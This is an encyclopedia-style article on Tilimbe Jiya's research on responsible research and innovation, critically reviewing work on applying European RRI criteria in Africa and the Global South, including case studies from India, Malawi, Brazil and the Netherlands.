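# Tilimbe Jiya on responsible research and innovation in Africa and the Global South

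## Responsible research and innovation, and Jiya's part in the debate

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is an approach to governing science and technology that tries to align research with society's values, needs and expectations, largely by involving the people it affects. European academics and officials gave RRI its present form in the early 2010s, and the European Commission made it a theme of its research funding. Tilimbe Jiya, a researcher in project management and information systems, worked at De Montfort University in Leicester and then at the University of Northampton. Jiya came to RRI through the narrower question of what a research project gains by bringing in outsiders. From 2019, Jiya, Kutoma Wakunuma, a De Montfort specialist in the social effects of information technology, and several others examined whether RRI suits countries with far less money and weaker public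 institutions than those where it began.

### From academic debate to funding policy

The academic debate came first, and de Saille (2015) traces it to work on science and society and on the governance of new fields such as nanotechnology, whose risks were still unknown. Writers differed over the details but broadly agreed that innovation should serve social needs, that researchers should respond as the ethical, social and environmental effects of their work change, and that the public should join the usual stakeholders in two-way consultation. In this literature, a stakeholder is any person or group that affects a project or is affected by it.

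The Commission quickly turned the idea into policy. EHNE, a digital encyclopaedia of European history, traces the Commission's list of RRI themes to a workshop in 2011. A larger conference followed in Odense, Denmark, in April 2012, mostly for people from science policy, industry and universities. There, Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, then the European commissioner for research, linked the list to funding. Slides from FFG, the Austrian research funding agency, quote her promise that Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, "will support the six keys".

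Her message to the Odense conference also appears in the European Commission's *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2012), a leaflet for the general public. European Sources Online, a catalogue of EU documents, quotes the leaflet as defining RRI as societal actors working together throughout the research process so that both the process and its results fit the "values, needs and expectations of European society". Wakunuma and Jiya (2019), in *Stakeholder Engagement and Responsible Research & Innovation in promoting Sustainable Development*, define RRI in almost the same words but omit "European". According to EHNE, the Commission's themes also reflected the EU's Lisbon treaty and the goal of European economic growth, so they had regional purposes from the start.

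Within the Commission, RRI developed in the Science in Society programme. In *Responsible Research and Innovation*, a short history of the term, Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe identify democratic control over the purposes of research as one of its distinguishing features. The successor programme, Science with and for Society, funded projects that studied RRI or tried to spread it. On RRI's wider uptake in EU research, IHS's *The EU Promotes Responsible Research and Innovation in Principle* reports the 2020 conclusion of Novitzky and colleagues that the EU supported RRI in principle, but "implementation leaves much to be desired". One of those colleagues, the philosopher Vincent Blok, published with Wakunuma and Jiya a year later.

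### Six keys and four dimensions

Two descriptions of RRI are in circulation, and much of the later argument turns on the difference between them. The older policy description is the Commission's list of keys, which some documents call pillars. Wakunuma and Jiya name five of them. Wakunuma, de Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Reconceptualising responsible research and innovation from a Global South perspective*, refer to six. The one missing from the earlier article is governance, as the full list in Eric (2020), in *RRING*, confirms. In outline, the keys ask for the following:

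- Ethics: research respects fundamental rights and shared moral standards.
- Public engagement: researchers work with citizens, companies, officials and civil groups.
- Gender equality: women take a full part in research, and researchers consider gender in what they study.
- Open access: anyone can read the results without paying.
- Science education: schools and other bodies equip people to understand research and take part in decisions about it.
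- Governance: policy makers set up the rules and bodies that make the other five happen.

The second description comes from academics working with British research funders. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) proposed four dimensions: anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. They developed these partly alongside a publicly funded project on geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate. Anticipation means thinking through where research could lead, including its unintended effects. Inclusion means involving a wide range of people while their views can still influence the work. Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own assumptions and motives, and responsiveness means that they change course in response to what they learn.

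The fourth dimension, responsiveness, is the most important. In *Towards a Framework for Responsible Innovation*, Owen (2014) describes the framework as linking the other three dimensions to individual, institutional or political responsiveness, so that deliberation can change the direction of innovation. Owen lists trials of the framework in synthetic biology, nanotechnology, finance and geoengineering.

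One of the cases in Jiya's doctoral thesis, a project to build a dynamic traffic management system that would improve air quality, shows how the two descriptions differ in use. A well-run team on a project of that kind could satisfy an assessor on every one of the keys. The assessor would ask whether the team protects drivers' data, whether it has consulted residents, how many women work on it, whether its papers are free to read, whether it has done anything with local schools, and who is accountable for all this.

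A second assessor, working from the four dimensions, asks different questions. Might the system reduce air pollution on one road by sending lorries down another? Did the people on the second road have a say before the engineers settled the design? Has the team asked itself why it chose to improve traffic flow instead of trying to reduce traffic? Will the routes change if residents object? The project that passed on all six keys could fail on these questions. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues make the same point in general terms in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, where they insist that a framework must cover the purposes of science as well as its products.

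The keys are practical for funders, who can count open-access papers much more easily than they can audit reflexivity. Wakunuma and Jiya nonetheless prefer the dimensions for work outside Europe because they find the keys too constricting.

### Jiya's doctorate and career

Jiya's earliest indexed paper, listed in the computer-science bibliography profile *Tilimbe Jiya*, is a 2015 article on ethical concerns about smartphone apps that monitor personal health. It predates all of this work on RRI. Jiya's doctorate at De Montfort followed in September 2018, supervised by Wakunuma and Bernd Stahl, a professor who works on RRI and computer ethics. SATORI, an EU project on assessing the ethical impact of research and innovation, funded the research.

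Jiya (2018), in *An Evaluation of Stakeholder Engagement in ICT Research Projects*, examined a claim that advocates of RRI often make but seldom test, that involving stakeholders leads to results that society wants. The thesis compares the traffic system with three other projects in information and communication technology (ICT), on saving energy, teaching in secondary schools and hearing aids. Jiya concluded that the value of engagement depended mainly on whether the project had identified its stakeholders carefully, whether the form of engagement suited them, and why the project was engaging them.

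Jiya recommended combining three kinds of evaluation to judge that value. Theory-based evaluation sets out the steps by which an activity should produce its result, called a theory of change, and looks for evidence at each step. Case-based evaluation studies particular projects closely, and participatory evaluation lets the people involved help judge the work. The thesis includes a theory of change for each project and one for all four together.

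These qualitative findings come from four cases and concern projects rather than countries. But if engagement works only when a team picks the right people and has a good reason for involving them, a tick against "public engagement" is weak evidence that a project is responsible, wherever it is based.

Jiya also worked at De Montfort as a research fellow on several EU-funded international projects. The 2019 articles list the address of the university's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility. By 2021 Jiya was a lecturer in project management at Northampton, a programme leader for a degree in the subject, and a member of the Centre for Sustainable Business Practices.

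### RRING

Jiya's work moved from projects to world regions through Responsible Research and Innovation Networking Globally, or RRING ("Networked Globally" in the official EU record). University College Cork coordinated the project, which ran from May 2018 to April 2021, according to MaREI's *RRING*. De Montfort was one of the partners. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *RRING and GRRIP* lists a budget of €2,999,545 from Science with and for Society.

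The Commission's call for proposals sought comparative studies that would take account of "the situation of developing countries", according to *A Linked-up Global World of RRI* in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. It also suggested that RRI could become a competitive advantage for Europe and contribute to European jobs and growth, so applicants had to study the rest of the world partly for Europe's benefit.

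Wakunuma and Jiya summarised the plan in a May 2019 conference poster, *Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT4D*. RRING would cover five regions: Africa; Asia Pacific; Eastern Europe; Latin America and the Caribbean; and Western Europe and North America. It would work in four domains, listed on the poster as ICT, energy, "bio-waste" and waste management. "Bio-waste" looks like a slip, because the Commission's call has "bio-economy".

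The central task was to map the six keys against some of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 targets for health, education, equality and the environment that the members of the United Nations adopted in 2015. The goals are an appealing choice because governments on every continent have signed up to them, while few outside Europe have signed up to RRI. CORDIS's *Responsible Research and Innovation Networked Globally*, the project's final periodic report, describes the goals as a "global common denominator". In the same report, the partners promised not to produce a global framework to be enforced from above. They wrote that each region was advancing its own agenda and that convergence would come from mutual learning. CORDIS's *Responsible Research and Innovation Networked Globally (RRING)* adds that people elsewhere may deal with the same issues under other names. Wakunuma, Jiya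 and their co-authors later built on that idea with the term "RRI-like practice", meaning work that pursues RRI's aims without its name or official criteria.

RRING's make-up was somewhat at odds with this. CORDIS's *A global network for responsible research* lists 22 participants besides the coordinator, counting some that left early. Twenty have European addresses, and the other two are in Tokyo and Pretoria. None is in Latin America or in a least developed country, the United Nations' term for the poorest and most vulnerable states. One of the twenty, UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, has a Paris address but brought a wider reach, and the researchers collected data well beyond the partners' countries. Eric reports that a global survey of researchers and innovators drew 2,198 responses that were at least 70 per cent complete. But the partners who framed the questions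 were overwhelmingly European, and they started from a European list.

The project delivered much of what it had promised, including recommendations for five regions, though it had originally planned for seven. It launched a lasting network at its closing meeting in April 2021. CORDIS's *New Global Community for Mutual learning and Collaboration* describes the network's continuing work as training, knowledge exchange and support for countries that report on their science standards.

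### Who wrote what

Jiya has few publications on the Global South, and Wakunuma is the first author of all of them. Wakunuma and colleagues use the term Global South for countries with developing or emerging economies. The publications are the poster and three articles. In their 2019 article on stakeholder engagement, Wakunuma and Jiya look at a women's handicraft organisation in Ahmedabad, India. A 2020 article by Wakunuma, Jiya and Aliyu is about using artificial intelligence (AI) to speed progress on health in least developed countries. The 2021 article, by Wakunuma, Fabio de Castro, Jiya, Edurne Inigo, Vincent Blok and Vincent Bryce, compares Malawi, Brazil and the Netherlands. The data for that comparison came from RRING, which also informed the 2019 article.

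Jiya's sole-authored work covers other subjects. *Stakeholders' Contribution towards Responsible Innovation in Information and Communication Technology Research Projects* (2019) continues the subject of the thesis, as does a 2021 article that uses theory of change to evaluate engagement. Another 2021 article applies an RRI framework to data governance in projects. *Ethical Implications of Predictive Risk Intelligence* is about software that forecasts business risks.

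A third group of papers, which Jiya wrote as part of a team around Stahl, deals with the ethics of AI in general. Ryan, Antoniou, Brooks, Jiya, Macnish and Stahl wrote a 2019 conference paper and a 2020 article on AI, big data and the SDGs, then a 2021 article that compares academic writing on AI ethics with what organisations do. Stahl, Antoniou, Ryan, Macnish and Jiya wrote another article on how organisations respond to ethical problems with AI. Macnish, Wright and Jiya contributed a scenario about predictive policing to a 2020 book.

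The argument about RRI in Africa appears only in joint work, written as "we", and none of the titles under Jiya's name alone concerns the Global South. This makes it hard to separate Jiya's own views on the subject from those of the co-authors. The claims in the 2021 article belong to all six authors. Assigning the article's three countries to individual authors by biography would be guesswork, even though de Castro studies environmental governance in Latin America, Inigo and Blok had posts at Wageningen in the Netherlands, and Jiya's thesis thanks family and friends in Malawi.

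There is little record of Jiya's later work. A list that the University of Northampton generated in March 2026 has nine items by Jiya, none dated after 2021. Lancashire Online Knowledge's *Items where Author is "Jiya, Tilimbe"*, from July 2026, has four, the latest from 2021. The computer-science bibliography lists the article on organisational responses to AI under 2022, but Northampton dates it to 2021. None of these lists is complete. Northampton's omits the 2019 article on ICT projects and the one on predictive risk, and the citation aggregator Rankless counts 13 papers in *Tilimbe Jiya*. Such gaps are common in university repositories and are not evidence that Jiya has stopped publishing or changed position. The joint articles on the Global South date from 2019 to 2021, before most people had used a generative AI system.

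## The objection to European criteria, and the question of who takes part

In their first joint article on the Global South, which is only seven pages long, Wakunuma and Jiya object to how RRI has spread beyond Europe, then describe a women's craft organisation in India as an example of local engagement. The example supports the objection less than it first appears to.

### The case against importing the keys

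Many people regard RRI as a European concern because it seems to have started in Europe, and Wakunuma and Jiya think this makes it feel "more Eurocentric than global". In their view, people all over the world already practise RRI but do it or understand it differently from Europeans, so only the name and the official list are European. They do not conclude that other regions should do without RRI.

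They then call the EU keys "somewhat constrictive" and write that the four dimensions suit RRI better. They name no project that the keys held back, but a brief remark about India suggests what they have in mind. Research there by RRI-Practice, another EU-funded project, had proposed an idea of equity broader than gender equality. An assessor using the keys would ask an Indian laboratory how many women it employs, but would have no heading for caste, language or income. Asking whom the laboratory had left out could bring up all of these.

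That is a good reason to prefer the dimensions, but they come from Britain and so are as European as the keys. Wakunuma and Jiya do not discuss this.

Finally, researchers should find out how people in a region "do" and "define" RRI before introducing it there. Wakunuma and Jiya present RRING as a project that works this way, although its partners also started with the six keys.

### What the workshops found

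Wakunuma and Jiya support this proposal with findings from RRI-Practice, a project that ran from September 2016 to August 2019. Wittrock, Forsberg and colleagues (2021) explain in *Implementing Responsible Research and Innovation* that it covered 23 organisations that carry out or fund research, in 12 countries. Seven were European, and the others were Australia, Brazil, China, India and the United States. None was in Africa. The project held a workshop in each country and found that awareness of RRI was low, but that participants responded well once they had heard about and discussed it. Wakunuma and Jiya suggest that awareness may have been low because the project had introduced RRI as a "Eurocentric import".

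The way the organisers introduced RRI cannot explain the low awareness of it, because participants had not come across the idea before the workshop. Importing RRI badly would more plausibly have led them to reject it, or to accept it only on paper. *Implementing Responsible Research and Innovation in Research Funding and Research Conducting Organisations* (Forsberg, Shelley-Egan and colleagues, 2018) reports little awareness of RRI in two richer countries, Japan and Australia, as well as in Brazil, India and China.

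The organisers had also tried to do much of what Wakunuma and Jiya recommend. According to RRI-Practice's *The first national workshop took place in Norway*, the workshops were meant to explore how people in different national cultures understand responsibility in science. An Indian policy institute, Research and Information System for Developing Countries, ran the Indian workshop in April 2017. RRI-Practice lists people from government, funding agencies, industry and civil society among the attendees. Forsberg and colleagues wanted to study each organisation's own idea of responsibility, which they call "de facto RRI", and warned against a paternalist approach.

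But the project also aimed to promote RRI around the world. Participants knew that their hosts favoured the idea, and the workshops could be small, with 13 people at the Norwegian one. A warm reception at these workshops is therefore only modest evidence that RRI suits a country.

The workshops also complicate the preference for the dimensions. Wakunuma and Jiya acknowledge that most of the keys already appear in national innovation activities, though not science education, which people found too vague. Forsberg and colleagues add that participants who were new to RRI concentrated on the keys because they could match them to debates and policies at home. Organisations already familiar with RRI objected to reducing it to keys and wanted a deeper change in the relationship between science and society.

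On this evidence, the keys were easier for newcomers to start with, though that does not make them the right criteria. RRI-Practice's *Preliminary reflections from our experiences with RRI in practice* notes that the organisations' policies on ethics, open access and gender equality had separate origins and often belonged to different departments. A university with all three may never have asked what its research is for. Forsberg and colleagues suggest treating the keys as preconditions for a broader kind of RRI, with the balance between keys and dimensions depending on how far each country has come on its "development journey". Wakunuma and Jiya could fairly reply that this assumes every country develops along the same path, with Europe further along it.

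### Vasen's earlier warning

Federico Vasen, a specialist in science policy then at the National University of Quilmes in Argentina, had raised a similar objection some years earlier in an article for SciDev.Net, a news site on science and development. Vasen warned that developing countries might copy responsible innovation uncritically, as they had copied other policies from richer countries. Vasen's reasons are more specific than Wakunuma and Jiya's. Most developing countries receive new technologies as finished products, so people there can do little to influence their design. Public distrust is the main obstacle to new technology in rich countries, but controversy in poorer ones tends to arise over natural resources and the injustices that come with exploiting them.

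Vasen (2017) worked out this objection for Latin America in *Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries*, a chapter in *Responsible Innovation 3* (edited by Asveld, van Dam-Mieras and colleagues, 2017). Vasen separates RRI's core ideas, which matter everywhere, from its tools. The tools, such as consensus conferences and citizens' juries, come from Europe and work only where opponents are still willing to talk to each other.

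Often they are not. When a Finnish company planned a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, protesters closed a bridge between the two countries for almost four years. In the Patagonian town of Esquel, residents opposed large-scale mining in a referendum in 2003. Vasen argues that RRI has to make room for this kind of politics. The chapter proposes four other additions:

- attention to older technologies, such as dams, as well as emerging ones;
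- a view of the whole supply chain, from the mining of lithium or coltan to the dumping of electronic waste;
- a link with "inclusive innovation", which aims to reduce poverty and inequality;
- dialogue with indigenous peoples and others who hold traditional knowledge.

Vasen's criticism applies to the dimensions as much as to the keys. Inclusion, as RRI's advocates usually describe it, starts with an invitation from the people in charge, but protesters on a bridge take part without one. Vasen also identifies an obstacle that has little to do with Europe. Many policy makers in developing countries believe that discussing the risks of technology must wait until their economies have grown, which Vasen calls the "luxury argument". Vasen replies that ignoring risks does harm too, as many environmental disasters show, and that governments should always consider a technology's acceptability together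 with economic development.

In the chapter, Vasen argues from published cases, nearly all of them Latin American, rather than from a new study. Still, Vasen explains what RRI lacks more fully than Wakunuma and Jiya do. They cite Vasen only once, for the definition of RRI, which Vasen had quoted from an EU press release.

### Who speaks for a region

Researchers who study how a region defines responsibility have to decide whom to ask. In India, Wittrock and colleagues found a stable official view, dating back to the first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that science should serve national development and that scientists can judge for themselves what society needs. Technocrats or scientists have headed the government's science departments since the 1950s, and there are few procedures for consulting the public.

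Krishna Ravi Srinivas and Poonam Pandey give another Indian answer in a chapter of the *International Handbook on Responsible Innovation* (2019). The chapter draws on J. C. Kumarappa and A. K. N. Reddy, two thinkers inspired by Gandhi, to put both responsible and low-cost innovation in an Indian context. This description comes from the handbook's contents as listed by Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation.

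A researcher who took the official view as India's own definition would end up with less public participation than the EU keys require. The Indian team in RRI-Practice told Wittrock and colleagues that RRI had been valuable because it brought together people who would not normally discuss how the country governs science. National policy had not given them an opportunity to do so, and the imported idea did.

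The handbook also shows who mostly defines the field internationally. Its editors presented it as a global resource, but 50 of its 58 contributors worked at organisations in Europe or North America. Of the other eight, four worked in China, two in India, two in South Africa and none in Latin America. This is strong evidence of where the field's institutions are, but weaker evidence of whose experience the field draws on, since a count by employer would place Wakunuma and Jiya themselves in Europe.

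### Gramshree

Wakunuma and Jiya's example of local practice is Gramshree, a non-governmental organisation in Ahmedabad that helps women earn a living from embroidery, patchwork and other handicrafts. It is also a haven for women who have suffered abuse or lost their husbands. Gulf News' *A ray of hope* dates Gramshree's beginnings to 1994, when Anandiben Patel helped a woman win a court case over abuse.

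The article is about how Gramshree could use ICT. Gramshree's coordinators understand what social media could do for sales, while the artisans mostly use mobile phones to keep in touch with friends and family. Wakunuma and Jiya report "a desire" to promote the women's work on social media but do not say whose desire it is.

To examine the different groups' positions, they carried out a stakeholder analysis in six steps:

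1. Identify the stakeholders by studying how people at Gramshree interact.
2. Sort them into broader categories.
3. Identify and rank each category's interests, meaning what its members value and expect from ICT.
4. Identify and rank each category's influence over the use of ICT, as the researchers and Gramshree's coordinators perceive it.
5. Place the categories on a grid of interest against influence.
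6. Work out what role each group could play in using ICT to support the women's empowerment.

The researchers used observation and informal conversations to draw a "rich picture", a diagram of the people involved and their roles. Managers commonly use a grid that separates people who care about a decision from people who can affect it, to see who has a large stake and little power.

The source of the rankings is unclear. Wakunuma and Jiya write that the interests and influences "were conjectured in a free exercise", but elsewhere they describe the rankings as reflecting the stakeholders' own standpoint. Both statements can be true only if the researchers drew on the conversations to guess the rankings. They do not say how many people they spoke to or how many of those were artisans, and they quote none of them.

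The guess may well be right about influence. *Gramshree, Ahmedabad* (Purohit and Gupta, 2017), a business-school case study, describes the board of trustees deciding how to market the women's goods. Gulf News reports that women who join must agree to have no more than three children and to keep educating the children they have. The artisans choose where to go on a monthly outing and have a community-run bank. From the outside, the organisation seems to do a good deal for its members but keep the main decisions at the top.

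The proposed use of the grid is therefore a concern. Wakunuma and Jiya suggest that managers could use it to align ICT with the needs of "the most important stakeholders", and that an organisation might engage groups according to their perceived technical competence. Women who use their phones only for simple communication would rank low by that measure, although the project is meant to empower them.

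Gramshree is a plausible illustration of RRI-like practice, but the article does not show how the artisans define responsibility. Wakunuma and Jiya also never ask whether the keys or the dimensions describe Gramshree better. A stronger study would have had the artisans do the ranking themselves and compared their grid with the coordinators'.

### Jiya's studies of European projects

Jiya's single-authored articles contain better evidence of what stakeholders think, but all of it comes from Europe. For the 2019 article, Jiya studied two ICT research projects in the United Kingdom: the traffic management system that also features in the doctoral thesis, and Smartspaces, which used smart meters to cut energy use in public buildings. Jiya invited 26 people and interviewed 11, for 45 minutes to an hour each. Those invited were researchers, software designers, advisers, sponsors, and people from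 industry and local government. The listed roles did not include ordinary drivers or residents.

The interviewees struggled to say how they contributed to responsibility because they were unsure what the word meant. One asked Jiya to explain it. Another began with the tasks in a job description, then guessed that responsible innovation must be "the air quality side of things". Their uncertainty weakens the explanation that Wakunuma and Jiya gave in the same year for low awareness of RRI abroad, because the interviewees worked on research projects in one of the countries where RRI took shape.

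Jiya found six barriers to their contributions. Partners worked in different ways, and some failed to deliver data they had promised. People feared change. Money or time ran short unexpectedly, as when one company's financial trouble led to a two-year extension. Nothing compelled anyone to take responsibility seriously, and other goals came first. One interviewee called this last barrier the biggest and said what counts is a cut in costs or a policy that requires responsible behaviour. Jiya's 11 interviews are enough to show that these barriers exist, but not how common they are.

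In a later, larger study, *Using Theory of Change to evaluate the role of stakeholder engagement* (2021), Jiya examined five projects in Europe funded by the European Commission. Four covered the same subjects as the projects in the thesis, and the fifth encouraged girls and women to take up science and technology. Jiya conducted 20 interviews and eight follow-ups, gave out 50 questionnaires and read project documents. The resulting theory of change runs from preconditions, such as funding and willing participants, through the reasons for engagement and the activities involved, to outcomes such as greater awareness of social problems. In one of Jiya's examples, researchers gain knowledge through consultation and then pay more attention to ethics.

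The study cannot establish that engagement caused these outcomes. Jiya chose projects that were likely to give similar results, so the study had no project without engagement for comparison. Many participants declined to help, and Jiya pieced together much of the theory after the events. Jiya warns that people looking back tend to "construct convincing tales of why an outcome materialized or not". Jiya also acknowledges that the sample has a "Euro-centric perspective" and recommends studies in other parts of the world.

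In all five projects, organisers chose most stakeholders through existing networks, because somebody already knew them or knew of their expertise. This is a quick way to assemble a capable group, but it tends to miss people the organisers have never met.

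## The comparison of Malawi, Brazil and the Netherlands

In the 2021 article, Wakunuma and colleagues try to redefine RRI so that it covers both the Global South and the Global North. They propose a continuum with the formal, technology-centred RRI of the Netherlands at one end, informal community work in Malawi at the other, and Brazil in between. The proposal goes further than the 2019 objection to the keys and draws on evidence from three countries instead of one craft organisation.

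### Three contrasting countries

The comparison covers a developed economy (the Netherlands), an emerging one (Brazil) and a developing one (Malawi), chosen for their differences. The figures come from GO-SPIN, UNESCO's database on national science policies.

| | Malawi | Brazil | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development staff per million people | 257.9 | 2,367.7 | 11,206.8 |
| Publications per million people | 18.4 | 1,934.7 | 1,443.4 |
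| Patents granted per million people | 1.14 | 34.60 | 135.30 |
| GDP per person (US dollars) | 300.3 | 8,650 | 45,637.9 |
| Income inequality (Gini index) | 54.0 | 51.3 | 29.3 |
| Government effectiveness (higher is better) | 50 | 51 | 98 |

The Netherlands has more than 40 times as many research staff per head as Malawi. Brazil is in between on most rows, though it supposedly publishes more per head than the Netherlands with about a fifth of the staff, a surprising result that needs checking. Malawi and Brazil are almost level on government effectiveness, yet Brazil has an established system of public research funding. This casts some doubt on the article's claim that Malawi's innovation is informal partly because its institutions are weak.

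### The interviews and their interpretation

The article reports 16 interviews but lists eight in Brazil, four in the Netherlands and five in Malawi, which makes 17. A breakdown by type of interviewee adds up to 16 and matches the Dutch and Malawian numbers, so Brazil probably had seven. The Malawian interviewees were a researcher, three people from industry and one from a non-governmental organisation (NGO). The text also mentions citizens, but the breakdown has no category for them.

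The interviewers did not expect people to know about RRI, so they asked how interviewees tackled large social problems and involved stakeholders in their work. This was sensible, given how many of Jiya's British interviewees had struggled with the word "responsible". The researchers also studied policy documents and local projects. They then compared their impressions and drew on their own earlier research in the three countries, a process they call "sensemaking".

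The six researchers' conclusions are hard to trace back to the interviews. They quote none of the interviewees, and the closest they come is a paraphrase of the views of one company's research director. Researchers with this much experience can still produce good ideas by talking to each other.

### One project from each country

The Dutch example is PEFerence, a consortium of European companies working on sustainable plastics from biological materials. Avantium, a Dutch chemical company, leads it, and Lego is among the companies interested in using the plastics. Horizon 2020 funded the large-scale research needed to bring them to market. The authors see this as typical of a country where business opportunities drive research and public funders attach ethical and social conditions to grants. They do not say whether any member of the public influenced PEFerence, and they acknowledge that RRI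 has made little progress among Dutch businesses.

In Malawi, about a third of water points do not work at any given time. BASEflow, a company founded in 2017, helps map every water point in the country. It also works to protect the land around water sources, tries out new ways of running water services, and trains people to hold providers to account. Wakunuma and colleagues consider its work typical of Malawian social innovation because it involves communities and shares knowledge, including indigenous knowledge. However, they give no example of indigenous knowledge in the activities they describe, and they cite only BASEflow itself for the case.

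The Brazilian example is Natura, one of Latin America's largest cosmetics companies. It works with farmers' cooperatives and other local groups to replace ingredients from large single-crop plantations with ingredients from more varied farms and managed forest. According to the article, farmers and the company have an equal say in designing and testing the new methods. This is the strongest claim about participation in any of the three cases, and the article supports it by citing a paper that de Castro had co-written but not yet published.

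### Capital-oriented and livelihood-oriented RRI

The paper derives two kinds of RRI from these cases. Capital-oriented RRI is formal and top-down, and usually aims at new technology. Livelihood-oriented RRI is informal and bottom-up, and deals with local problems, often in the countryside.

| | Capital-oriented RRI | Livelihood-oriented RRI |
|---|---|---|
| Main driver | Private investment and public funding | The need to make a living |
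| Where innovation happens | Multinational companies and universities | Communities |
| Kind of knowledge | Formal and scientific | Indigenous and other local knowledge has a larger role |
| Leading organisations | Companies, universities and policy makers | Community groups, NGOs, social enterprises and small firms |
| Role of policy | Government sets the direction | A "policy vacuum", though politicians sometimes take an interest |

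The scheme has no place for foreign donors, although the authors describe Malawi as dependent on them.

Brazil's position on the continuum is also less clear than it looks. The paper calls the country a hybrid because export industries with little public participation exist alongside small community projects such as seed banks. This puts Brazil at both ends of the continuum rather than in the middle. Natura, a large private company, is a hybrid in another sense because it shares decisions with small farmers. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from Brazil, because only Natura shows the two kinds of RRI working together.

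The choice of projects also affects the result. If the comparison had been between a Dutch village's energy cooperative and a foreign mining company in Malawi, the results for the two countries would have been reversed. The cases illustrate the two kinds of RRI, but they cannot show which kind is more common in each country.

### The argument

The authors' case against a single worldwide standard has four steps:

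1. European RRI assumes strong public institutions, formal research funding and technological products.
2. Much innovation in Malawi, and some in Brazil, starts from what a community needs.
3. This work can meet RRI's aims without using its vocabulary.
4. Fixed keys drawn up for European research therefore overlook it.

They also argue that European RRI reflects an individualist culture that values privacy, anonymity and autonomy, whereas societies in the Global South have stronger community ties and greater inequality.

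The description of European RRI is largely right. *Starting from hopelessness*, a critique of RRI and the SDGs, traces RRI to European policy makers' worries about technologies that the public had not accepted, such as genetically modified food. It quotes a definition by René von Schomberg, then a European Commission official, in which RRI concerns the innovation process and its "marketable products". This definition fits poorly with innovations that produce nothing to sell, such as a better way for villagers to look after their well.

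But these assumptions do not suit all of Europe either. Wakunuma and colleagues cite research that found the framework harder to apply in southern and eastern Europe. The four dimensions also rest on far fewer assumptions than the keys, since people can apply them without a grant or a product.

### Who starts the work

The second step is weaker because the authors do not separate meeting a community's need from letting the community lead. BASEflow meets an obvious need, but it is a company that works with the Malawian government and belongs to the Climate Justice Water Futures Programme, which the Scottish Government funds. This does not make its work less useful, and outside money can support local decisions. But to call the work "bottom-up", we would need to know who decided to map the water points and whether villagers could have changed the plan.

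*A retrospective analysis of responsible innovation for low-technology innovation* (Hartley, McLeod and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study that included Malawi, looked at this problem more closely. It examined a £685,000 project on why so few households in southern Africa had taken up cleaner or more efficient stoves. About three billion people cook and heat their homes with solid fuels such as wood, charcoal and dung, and the smoke damages their health. The University of Nottingham led the project team, which collected data in seven African countries.

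The team applied for funding before its British funder adopted a framework for responsible innovation, or RI, as British funders call it. The framework's four parts are to anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Hartley and colleagues later examined what difference it might have made to the project. The partners had disagreed about what counted as an "improved" stove. Some meant electric or gas stoves, while others included better wood and charcoal burners. They had also disagreed about whether to hold detailed conversations with a few households or give questionnaires to many. These differences became clear only at a meeting a year after the project began, and Hartley and colleagues think an early exercise in anticipation could have revealed them. Nottingham then took charge to keep the work moving, which undermined its wish to develop the project jointly with its African partners.

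The team had more success with public cooking events. In Malawi, volunteers cooked local dishes on various stoves in front of manufacturers and the energy minister. The cooks wanted stoves that were fast, easy to control and suited to local food, but manufacturers cared more about smoke and fuel. At this event and a similar one in Zambia, manufacturers and sellers began to reconsider features they had thought unimportant, such as whether a stove could hold a large pot.

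Hartley and colleagues expected users to have more influence over a simple technology than over an advanced one. They found that experts still drove stove design, and that manufacturers and policy makers tended to assume people would accept the stoves once someone explained the benefits. Researchers call this assumption the "deficit model" because it treats disagreement as a lack of knowledge.

Wakunuma and colleagues cite this study as evidence of interest in responsible innovation in Malawi. They report that the framework helped to structure discussion but omit the finding most relevant to their own argument, that users had little say. The stove's development was largely top-down, although it looks like a livelihood-oriented innovation because it is small, cheap and meant for poor rural households.

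The cookstove study has a limitation similar to that of the 2021 article. Three of its five authors had worked on the project, and the only focus group was with the British investigators. The African partners might have given a different account of what went wrong. The framework's benefits are also hypothetical, since nobody used it at the time.

### The policy vacuum

Wakunuma and colleagues see some advantage in the lack of government policy on RRI in the Global South, because community groups and small firms can adapt RRI to local needs without unsuitable instructions from above. They add that good government support is "arguably beneficial".

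The paper's examples suggest that formal public policy can be essential to giving communities influence over research. Malawi has policies to protect indigenous knowledge. Brazil's Food Acquisition Programme, which began in the early 2000s, enabled local farmers to sell produce to schools and hospitals across the country. Brazilian public universities let researchers spend part of their contracted time on requests from local communities. The paper contrasts this with the Netherlands, where research funders or the researchers themselves mostly decide which questions to study. The Malawian and Brazilian policies give communities more influence over research than consultation alone does.

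People who face a real gap in regulation do not seem to find it liberating. In *Situating the social sciences in responsible innovation in the global south*, Ledingham, Opesen and colleagues (2023) studied plans to control malaria with gene drive mosquitoes. A gene drive is a genetic modification that each of the insect's offspring has up to a 99 per cent chance of inheriting, so it could spread through a whole population. The study drew on 16 interviews from Mali, 19 from Uganda and a 2021 workshop in Kampala. Uganda had no specific law to regulate these mosquitoes, and its president had twice sent a genetic engineering bill back to parliament. Several interviewees complained about inadequate regulation, and one asked whether Africans were "some kind of guinea pigs".

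Gene drive research also combines features of the two kinds of RRI. The need is local and urgent, and Malian and Ugandan scientists take part in the work. But the technology is very advanced, and much of the money comes from American philanthropists. The Gates Foundation, the main funder of gene drive research in Africa, offered no money for independent social science on the subject there. *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa*, a systematic review, gives a second example of advanced local work. It reports growing African capacity in AI research and entrepreneurship, with uses in farming, health care, education and finance.

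The interviews also show how engagement can look local without giving people much control. Interviewees stressed the importance of speaking local languages, eating with village leaders and winning over religious figures, but they most often saw the social scientist's job as getting communities to accept the mosquitoes. Ledingham and colleagues see some value in this, arguing that explaining malaria and biotechnology can give people more power to judge a project. The cookstove study is more critical of public education, although Hartley is an author of both. Only three of the 35 interviewees were community representatives, so the villagers' own views remain mostly unknown.

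### What the keys overlook

These cases support a limited form of the third step. Work can pursue RRI's aims under another name, but a local style of engagement is not enough to show that it does. A better test is whether the people consulted can change or stop the project.

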